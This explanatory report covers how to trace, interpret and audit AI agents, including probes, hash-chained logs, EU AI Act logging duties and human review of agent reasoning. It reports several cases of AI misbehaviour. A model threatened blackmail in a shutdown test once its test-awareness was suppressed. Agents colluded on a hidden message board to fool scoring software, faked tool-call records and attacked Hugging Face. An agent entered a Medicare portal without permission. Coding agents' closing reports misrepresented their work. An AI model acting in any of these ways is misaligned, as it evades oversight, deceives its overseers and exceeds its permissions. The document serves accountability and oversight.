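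The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is stronger because the researchers changed the model. In a staged test, the model read emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as it read. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. A company that looked only at the original test might have credited the model with good behaviour that partly depended on recognising a test.

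In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. More than nine tenths of the model's activity lies outside the patterns it detects. If a customer's spelling influenced the refund decision through that other activity, the lens might show nothing unusual.

### Probes and the decision to use a tool

A probe answers a narrower question, such as whether the model is treating the user as a child. It is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal activity. To train one, a researcher collects examples with known answers, records the activity for each, and finds the weights that best separate them. For a yes-or-no question the usual form is

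*p* = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*),

where *z* is the list of activity values, *w* holds a weight for each value, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. Once trained, a probe needs very little computation beyond running the model, so a company could use one on every run. TalkTuner, the dashboard that displays a model's assumptions about its user, relies on probes.

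In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Tatsat and Shater, two researchers at the bank Barclays, tested whether probes could warn about an agent's mistakes before it acts. They used two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took recorded agent runs from an Nvidia dataset and cut each one off just before a step. Then they averaged the model's activity over the last 32 tokens and converted it into sparse features with a sparse autoencoder. This tool is related to the transcoder, but it breaks down activity at one point in the model. One probe predicted whether the step needed a tool, and another predicted whether the tool call would be low, medium or high risk.

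| Probe | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed: accuracy | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed: always giving the commoner answer | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| Risk level: accuracy | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level: always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The rows for constant answers follow from the counts that Tatsat and Shater published. They show that the probe for tool need learned something real, while the risk probe's accuracy is high mostly because most calls were low risk. The risk probe is still somewhat useful, since it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma.

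Tatsat and Shater also tested the tool-need probes on a different benchmark without retraining them. The probes were right 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. However, the models' published error rates imply that about 88% of the steps in that benchmark needed a tool, so a program that always predicted "tool needed" would match the GPT-OSS probe and beat the Gemma one.

The researchers set the probe's most important features to zero and ran it again on ten steps per model. Removing ten features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer on 4 of the 10 steps, and removing 200 changed the Gemma probe's answer on 1. Removing random features made almost no difference. Probes that used the raw activity instead of sparse features were more accurate on the Nvidia data. Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse version because an auditor can see which features triggered a warning, although an auditor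 wouldn't learn much from the labels of the top features for tool need, such as "numbers and numerical data".

### A signal the model may not use

The control shows which features the probe relies on, but not which ones the agent relies on, because the researchers changed only the probe's input. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge this and say that, to find out, someone would have to alter the features while the model generates its action.

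Another reason to doubt that the probe detects the agent's decision is that its training labels came from the correct next step in the dataset. It therefore learned to predict whether the task needed a tool, not necessarily whether the model was about to call one. When GPT-OSS failed to call a tool it needed, the probe gave a warning in about 75% of cases. In the main test, it detected 74% of all steps that needed a tool. The probe thus seems to detect the need about equally well whether or not the model acts on it.

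That could make the probe a useful alarm, since it doesn't share the agent's mistakes. It would also raise many false alarms, because it reported a need for a tool on 23% of the steps that didn't require one. If the shop's agent issued a refund without looking up the order, a high score from the probe wouldn't prove that the model had detected the need for a lookup and not acted on it. The probe might have responded only to the order number in the customer's message. One way to check is to train a classifier on the text alone and see whether it performs as well.

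An experiment with the Jacobian lens shows that an internal pattern can affect some outputs and not others, so proof that it causes one kind of output doesn't show that it causes another. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French. When they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. All three tasks depended on the passage being in Spanish, but the continuation must have drawn on activity outside the replaced pattern.

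### Matching the output to training text

OLMoTrace searches a model's training data for long passages that match part of a reply word for word, rather than looking inside the model. It highlights the most distinctive matches and shows the documents that contain them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, released it in 2025 for its OLMo models, whose training data is public and runs to trillions of tokens.

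OLMoTrace is useful for checking whether a model has copied a text, or for finding where a strange claim may have come from. But a match with a training document doesn't show that the document influenced the reply. The same sentence may appear in thousands of documents, or the model may have put together a common phrase without learning it from any one of them. A document that expressed the same idea in other words could have influenced the reply more, and OLMoTrace wouldn't find it. To test influence directly, someone would have to retrain the model without the document and compare the replies, which is far too expensive to do for each question.

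This problem is worse with agents because much of what they write comes from documents they have just retrieved. Suppose the shop's assistant used an OLMo model and told the kettle's owner that "opened goods are subject to a 20% deduction". OLMoTrace might find that sentence on another retailer's website in the training data, even though the execution trace shows that the assistant got the rule from the shop's old returns policy.

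### What each method needs

| Method | Access it needs |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | The model's weights, its internal activity, and a transcoder trained for that model |
| Jacobian lens | The weights, the internal activity, and about 1,000 ordinary prompts |
| Probe | The internal activity, and examples with known answers |
| Test by altering features | The ability to change internal activity while the model runs |
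| OLMoTrace | The reply and a searchable copy of the training data |

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and read or change its internal activity. A customer of a closed model gets back only text and, sometimes, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. That isn't enough to build an attribution graph or train a probe on the model. The customer also can't use OLMoTrace unless the provider makes the training data searchable. The customer can still change the prompt and compare the answers, as in the spelling test. This can show that something in the prompt matters, but not how it affects the computation inside the model.

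The tools for open models are now free. Anthropic credits Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two researchers on its fellowship programme, with developing an open library for attribution graphs. The software package *circuit-tracer* calculates a graph, displays it in a browser and lets the user alter features to test it, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, has published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. It also hosts a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on open models. A shop that uses a closed model could study an open one instead, but a bias it found there might not exist in the closed one.

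A provider has access to the model's internal activity but would struggle to store all of it. A model with 60 layers might produce 5,000 numbers per layer for each token. At two bytes per number, the 1,980 input tokens of the call that requested the kettle refund would produce about 1.2 GB of activity, not counting the individual neurons. The provider can instead recompute the activity later, apart from small rounding differences, because it depends on the weights and the tokens the model received. This requires the exact prompt and the same version of the model. If nobody captured the content of the headphones run, or the provider has since deleted that version, nobody can recover the computation behind the refusal, even with full access to the provider's systems.

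## Using traces to check rules and assign responsibility

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $640 for a coffee machine. The trace shows the tool call, the amount and the payment service's reply, and every span finished without an error. It doesn't show whether the agent had permission to pay. That depends on facts outside the run, such as a rule that refunds over $500 need a supervisor's approval. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, calling observability descriptive and governance prescriptive.

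### What a record of permission adds

To judge the refund months later, an auditor would need the shop to have stored a few more facts with the payment:

| Fact | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and for whom | `refund-assistant`, version 12, for the customer on order 7741; the returns desk is responsible for it |
| Permission in force | May refund up to $500; a supervisor must approve anything higher |
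| Rule version | `returns-policy-v4`, in force since 1 June |
| Approval | Supervisor on duty, 14:02: $640 to the original card for order 7741 |
| Model version | The exact version that the provider reported for this call |

The entries have to preserve the settings as they were at 14:02. If the shop stores only a link to its current settings and raises the limit to $1,000 in July, an unapproved payment from June will look legitimate.

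Approvals need the most care. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes rules that software would check before each of an agent's actions. One sample rule blocks a high-risk agent from acting outside the company unless a human approval appears earlier in the run. Any approval would satisfy this rule as written, so a supervisor who approved a $20 voucher would also have allowed the $640 payment. The shop can prevent this by storing the amount, recipient and order with each approval and making the payment tool check that they match the request.

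The trace should also store what the supervisor saw. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given a long block of text under time pressure may approve everything. They argue that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of the EU's rule on human oversight while defeating its purpose. Even if only 2% of the shop's 50,000 daily runs needed approval, at two minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours a day, or about four full-time people.

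With these entries, the shop can distinguish cases that look identical in the trace. If nobody approved the refund, the payment tool paid without checking for approval, and its developers need to fix it. If the supervisor approved it because the agent had described a used machine as unopened, the fault lies in the agent's summary. If someone mistakenly set the limit to $5,000, the agent and the tool both followed their settings. Who has to pay for the loss also depends on contracts and local law, but a court would need to know which of these happened.

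### Rules about the order of steps

Some rules can't be checked one step at a time. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. Each action may be harmless, but together they could leak data.

Suppose the shop adopts the rule "no outside email after reading customer records", and an agent is looking for a missing parcel:

| Step | Action | Agent has permission for this action | Customer record read earlier | Result under the rule |
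|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the delivery policy | Yes | No | Pass |
| 2 | Email the courier | Yes | No | Pass |
| 3 | Read the customer's record | Yes | No | Pass |
| 4 | Summarise the case | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| 5 | Email the courier again | Yes | Yes | Breach |

An ordinary permission check depends only on which agent is acting and the type of action. Steps 2 and 5 are the same type of action by the same agent, so the check has to treat them alike. Allowing email would let the breach at step 5 through, while forbidding it would also block step 2, which the rule permits. Scanning the text of each email wouldn't solve this either, because the rule forbids the second email even if it contains no customer details.

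A check on the whole path needs very little memory. The software keeps one value, which starts as "no" and changes to "yes" when the agent reads a customer record, and looks at it before every outside email. Kaptein and colleagues write such rules in the general form

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where *A* is the agent, *P* is the path so far, *s*\* is the action the agent wants to take next, and Σ holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action would break the rule. For the email rule, π is 1 if *s*\* is an outside email and *P* includes reading a customer record, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary permission check is the special case that ignores *P* and Σ. Putting the rule in the system prompt makes a breach less likely, but nothing stops the agent if it sends the email anyway.

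The shared facts matter when agents divide up the work. If the parcel agent summarizes a customer record and gives the summary to a second agent, which emails the courier, neither agent's own path includes both reading the record and sending the email. The shop would have to record that the summary came from a customer record and pass that fact along with the summary. Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared ledger for this, though they haven't settled how much one agent's record should affect the checks on another.

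Rules can also give scores between 0 and 1. The shop might rate data from 0 to 5 for sensitivity and score each outside email by the most sensitive data the agent has read, divided by 5. After an agent reads a customer record rated 4, the score is 0.8. To combine several rules, the framework uses

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

If a second rule scores 0.1, the total is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. The company chooses the totals at which the software allows an action, pauses for a person or blocks it.

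These totals can be misleading. Twenty rules that each score 0.05 give a total of 0.64, so the shop might block an email that no single rule scored as a serious risk. The formula is also correct only if the rules are independent, and two rules that respond to the same customer record are not. Kaptein and Khan, who work for Kyvvu, a company developing such a product, acknowledge that its scores are severity ratings that nobody has compared with actual breaches. They also report no experiments, so for now a yes-or-no rule is easier to defend to an auditor than a score of 0.64.

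Kaptein and colleagues require every rule to give the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor who has the path, the shared facts and the version of the rule can repeat the check. An AI judge that reads the same run twice might give two different opinions.

Checking stored traces can detect a breach but, unlike checking before each action, cannot prevent one. A company that uses another firm's agent may have only stored traces, because the firm may supply logs but no way to interrupt the agent. A company can also test a new rule on stored traces. If the email rule would have stopped 3,000 ordinary messages to couriers last month, the shop should narrow it before enforcing it.

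Both checks can use only recorded steps. If the customer lookup has no span, the value stays at "no" and step 5 passes. An agent that can write and run its own code might read a record and send an email in what the trace shows as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting such code or running it in a sealed environment that the checking software can observe.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

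A company under investigation may be tempted to edit its own records. It can make later edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any data into a short value of fixed length. Each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*).

A toy version shows how this works. Let *H* multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new record and keep the remainder after division by 101. Start from 0, and let the records be 12, 64 and 9, where 64 is the amount of a refund. The hashes are:

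- *h*(1) = 12
- *h*(2) = 7 × 12 + 64 = 148, which leaves 47
- *h*(3) = 7 × 47 + 9 = 338, which leaves 35.

If someone later changes the 64 to 80, the second hash becomes 63 and the third becomes 46, so anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 35, will notice the change. This toy hash function is easy to cheat, because also changing the last record from 9 to 99 brings the final hash back to 35. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

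The company could still edit a record, recalculate all the later hashes and present a new, consistent chain, so it must give the latest hash to an outsider before any dispute arises. Surety, a company founded by the cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, began doing this in 1995 by printing a hash each week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. The shop could send its latest hash to its auditor every evening. The hash would reveal nothing about customers, and a computer could recalculate the hashes for the day's 3.6 GB of traces in under a minute.

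If the recalculated hash matches the one the auditor holds, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the records since the shop sent that hash. But someone could have edited a record that afternoon, before the shop sent the evening's hash. The match also doesn't prove that the original records were true or complete. Traccia, a monitoring product, adds SHA-256 hashes to traces and packages them as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for the company behind Traccia, write that such cryptographic records provide "immutable ground truth". "Immutable" is roughly fair if an outsider holds the latest hash, but "ground truth" is not, because hashing doesn't check whether an entry is true.

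An auditor can test whether the record is complete by comparing it with one that the shop doesn't control. If the payment service lists 412 refunds and the shop's chain contains 409, three are missing.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging for high-risk systems. These include safety components of some regulated products and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Refunds aren't on the list, so the requirement wouldn't apply to the shop's agent. A bank's agent that assesses whether people can repay a loan would normally be covered.

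| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions, including how to collect, store and interpret the logs where relevant |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
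| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements to the person affected |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month minimum. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

None of these articles explicitly requires a record of every step. Article 12 requires a record of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. It doesn't mention tool calls or written reasoning, or require hashing. It lists specific details to record only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

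A simple credit-scoring program might comply with Article 12 by logging one entry per decision. If an agent gathers its own evidence, the provider probably needs to log its tool calls to identify its risks, but this is an interpretation of the article. Kaptein and colleagues note that regulators and companies are still working out how the Act applies to agents.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, which is different from a right to the trace. It covers decisions based on most Annex III systems if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A rejected loan applicant could learn that the bank relied on the agent's assessment and that irregular income was the main reason. (EU data protection law gives a related right against automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled on how trade secrets affect it.)

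The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues still used in March. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 was also postponed. The European Commission originally proposed postponing Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law kept that scope, the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no practical effect until December 2027.

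Companies may eventually get more detail from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems. In 2025 it became a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. Following it would automatically count as complying with the AI Act only after the EU adopted it as a European standard and cited it in its Official Journal.

In the United States, Regulation B under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act places a comparable duty on lenders. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons, at least on request, and can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. For consumer loans, the lender must also keep the application, the information it used and the notice it sent for 25 months, about four times the EU's minimum for logs. Regulation B applies whether a person or a program made the decision,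 but it doesn't require a record of each step.

### Should an AI system have to explain more than a person does?

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people often hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer explains a refusal by giving reasons and isn't expected to describe what happened in their brain. The officer may not know what tipped the decision. On this view, an AI system that gives the same kind of reasons has explained enough. Article 86 and Regulation B are close to this position, since they require the main reasons but not the underlying calculation.

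This is a good argument about what to tell the customer, because the returns policy and the delivery date are enough for her to dispute a refusal, and nine spans would probably not help her. People's explanations can also hide bias. An employer's reason for rejecting one applicant may sound fine until someone compares it with a hundred other decisions, and the same comparison works for an AI system.

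But organisations don't rely only on explanations from their human staff. A bank clerk who moves money logs in under their own name, works within a limit and gets a second signature for large sums. If the clerk later gives a dubious explanation, the bank can check it against those records. Treating an agent like a clerk would therefore require most of the entries in the coffee-machine table, but not an attribution graph.

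### What the Hugging Face records established

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had far more evidence than most can expect. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

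About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of their test tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way.

The written reasoning was especially useful for understanding the agents' motive. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. An investigator who saw only their actions might have assumed that they wanted to steal the test's answers. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

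METR used the board to estimate how much was missing from the transcripts. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. However, most transcripts had small gaps, so METR had only a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board.

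Some of the surviving record was false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript listed one command while a different one ran. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents wanted to fake their transcripts because they believed, wrongly, that the scoring software would read them. A hash chain would have preserved the fake entries exactly as the agents wrote them. Recording tool calls somewhere the agent can't reach is better protection.

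The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR had to estimate them and could check its method against exact times for only 20 tool calls. A start time on every span would have made the estimates unnecessary.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR relied heavily on AI readers. These readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and used about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. One reader missed a large amount of data for some time before anyone noticed, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR found no sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule it out.

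In another case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Other agents on the message board had approved this, but none of them had any authority over Hugging Face's code. An AI reader still suggested that the approval might make the submission less worrying than it seemed. A log entry with only the word "approved" would not have shown that the approvers lacked authority, so an approval record has to identify who gave the approval and what they had authority to approve.

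The records show how work passed between agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received work that originated with one coordinating agent. But the investigation didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR could therefore identify which agents took part, but not which decisions at OpenAI had made the attack possible.

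The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to cover the active safeguards and any training that reinforced the behaviour. METR estimates that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### The delay in Australia

In the Australian case, OpenAI had a record for almost eight weeks before its staff documented what the agent had done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released to parliament:

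| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending enters a Medicare statistics portal without permission and retrieves non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the access internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
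| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |

OpenAI found the access while reviewing billions of past runs. The review followed the revelations about Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The records were detailed enough for OpenAI to tell the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

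Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. OpenAI sent that email 29 days after documenting the access. It said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

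By October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised processors to review some 50 petabytes of old records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. It was also checking tests from as far back as November 2025. A company that kept logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would, by October, have had none from before April. The Act's logging articles probably wouldn't have required these records, because those articles cover high-risk systems and the Act largely exempts testing and development before release.

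Checking runs as they happen can shorten the delay. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. Kwon said this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. A path rule might have helped with Medicare. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, so the software could have paused the run when the agent tried a second non-public source.

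In November, Australia's government accepted every recommendation of a review it had ordered into the incident. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Infobae notes that the announcement set no deadlines and didn't define the behaviour to be reported. A strict deadline would normally start when a company discovers an incident, so in the Medicare case it could have removed most of the 29 days before the email, but not the 54 before OpenAI documented the access. To shorten those 54 days, the law would also have to require companies to check their agents' records promptly.

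## Making the record readable

A person or program has to read agents' records to check them promptly. The average software-repair trace in TRAIL is over 600,000 tokens, or about 450,000 words, and would take 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The experts who marked TRAIL's errors spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, so they must have skipped most of the text in the long ones.

Everyday sessions are shorter but numerous. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The average transcript had 460 entries, 61 of them tool calls.

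### Cutting the length without hiding the fault

Much of the record's length is repeated message history. At six characters a word, the recorded input of the 40-call run in the storage example would take about 22 hours to read, but its distinct text would take only one hour. A viewer that prints each message once saves most of that time without hiding any content.

An hour is still too long for most readers, so many trace viewers group the steps and show the detail only on request. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, lists its actions under the steps of a plan. Each group collapses into a summary, and clicking an icon beside an action opens the screenshot from that moment.

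It matters who writes the summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a coding agent's closing message mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only this message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. Any summary omits some detail, but the messages left out just as much when the session later needed human correction, so a developer can't treat a thin summary as a warning sign. The more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its closing message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

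Such messages are hard to check with a second AI model. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested their own AI judge on 99 claims that simple matching couldn't settle, the judge accepted 66 and a human reader accepted 36. It is safer to have ordinary software build the summary from the log, for example by listing the amount paid and the policy version.

A viewer can also mark unusual steps. VibeTrace, the tool in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), marks errors for the user to click through and lets them branch off from an earlier step with new instructions. In one case, the error was a shell command whose argument list was too long. But a viewer that marks only errors would mark nothing in the kettle refund, so the shop would have to write its own rule, such as marking any refund made under an expired policy.

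Another option is to pause the agent and ask a person before any consequential action, as Magentic-UI does before actions it can't undo. In the coding sessions, 1,148 of the 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) looked irreversible, such as those that deleted a folder and its contents. Pausing at each would interrupt a developer only about once every five sessions. These pauses wouldn't help with a bad choice that is easy to reverse, such as relying on the wrong web page, even if every later step depends on it.

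Finally, the viewer can link each claim to its source, so that a reader can check one sentence without going through the run.

### One refund, four views

The shop could apply these choices to the kettle refund, in which the agent paid $64 instead of $80 under an expired policy, as follows:

| Reader | What the view shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | $64 of $80 refunded; 20% deducted because the kettle was open; a link to the rule; a button to dispute it | The steps, and the other documents the search found |
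| Support manager | Order, delivery date, amount, policy version and the dates it was in force; number of refunds under that version this week | Prompts, search scores, token counts, written reasoning |
| Developer | All nine spans with full text, including every search result | Other customers with the same problem, and what the shop intended its policy to be |
| Auditor | The agent's permissions, the policy version, any approval, and whether the hashes and payment totals match | Most of the conversation, and the technical cause |

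Small details determine whether each reader can find the fault. If the customer's link opens the returns policy on the shop's website, she will see that she should have received a full refund, but if it opens the expired policy that the agent used, the mistake will look correct. The manager needs the policy's end date because "version 3" alone doesn't show that the policy had expired.

The developer has the most information but no reason to open this run until somebody complains. The auditor could find intact hashes and a payment within the agent's limit, and pass the run. The auditor would catch the error only if their view compared the policy's dates with the date of the refund.

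### Do visible steps help people catch errors?

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that many studies from before chatbots were common found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI system even when it was wrong. The systems in those studies mostly did narrow jobs such as classification, so the results may not apply to language models that write fluent arguments.

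Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high school graduates. Each of them judged eight answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The participants had studied the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different beside the answers:

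| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Correct judgments overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. For full reasoning, these figures don't support the study's conclusion that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. But the full reasoning also didn't help people reject wrong answers, which is the main reason to inspect it. Only showing arguments for and against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers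 by much. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance.

The participants' ratings were a poor measure of how much the explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. People who found the full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly by those who found it unhelpful.

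Staff often have information the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict whether a company would hire each of 40 job candidates. Participants made their own prediction, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided. For the last 20 candidates, they also saw a personality fit rating that they knew the AI didn't have. They followed the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw short reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning.

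The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning and by 15.0 points with the long version. Part of that gap may be due to higher starting accuracy, since seeing the reasoning had slightly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates. Still, the result is a concern for the shop, whose situation is similar. A support manager who knows that the policy changed in June might read a tidy calculation of the 20% deduction and let it through.

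Links to sources are more useful than explanations for telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with prepared answers from a fictional chatbot. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

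Some studies report clear benefits from explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's step-by-step explanations, and the explanations raised their accuracy by 29%. How much explanations help depends heavily on how often they are right, and in the exam study half of the answers were wrong.

### Does a better layout help?

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students short solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats. Students correctly judged whether a solution was right 73.5% of the time with plain text and 85.6% with a clickable diagram. However, nine of the ten solutions each student saw contained an error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%. Finding the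 exact faulty step is a fairer test, and students did this 66.1% of the time with text and 85.2% with the diagram.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seem to find the opposite. When the reasoning was plain step-by-step text, their 50 participants located 95.5% of the inserted errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct examples. With the most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, they located 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct examples. That format was the most popular by only 13 votes to 11, and each format got at most 50 judgments in the error task.

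The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues displayed the same reasoning in different ways, while Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format. Adding colour, diagrams and step buttons to a record seems to help, but having a model rewrite it as a neat plan may not. Both studies used solutions of about four to seven steps, so neither provides much evidence about a transcript with 460 entries.

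Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used real agent runs in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once, and nine of them complained that its record was wordy or repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, a participant ordering pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, but the cart contained two.

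They then tried three summaries on another 12 people, who had to decide whether an agent's finished answer was correct. A flow chart of the process did worst. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flow chart makes any process look orderly. The best summary listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In the kettle example, it might include "Assumed that version 3 of the returns policy is in force", which a support manager could correct at once.

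With the final design, a third group of 12 people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), though a study this small could easily miss a moderate improvement. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. A company that surveyed its staff about this tool might hear that it was quick and reassuring without learning whether they were catching more mistakes.

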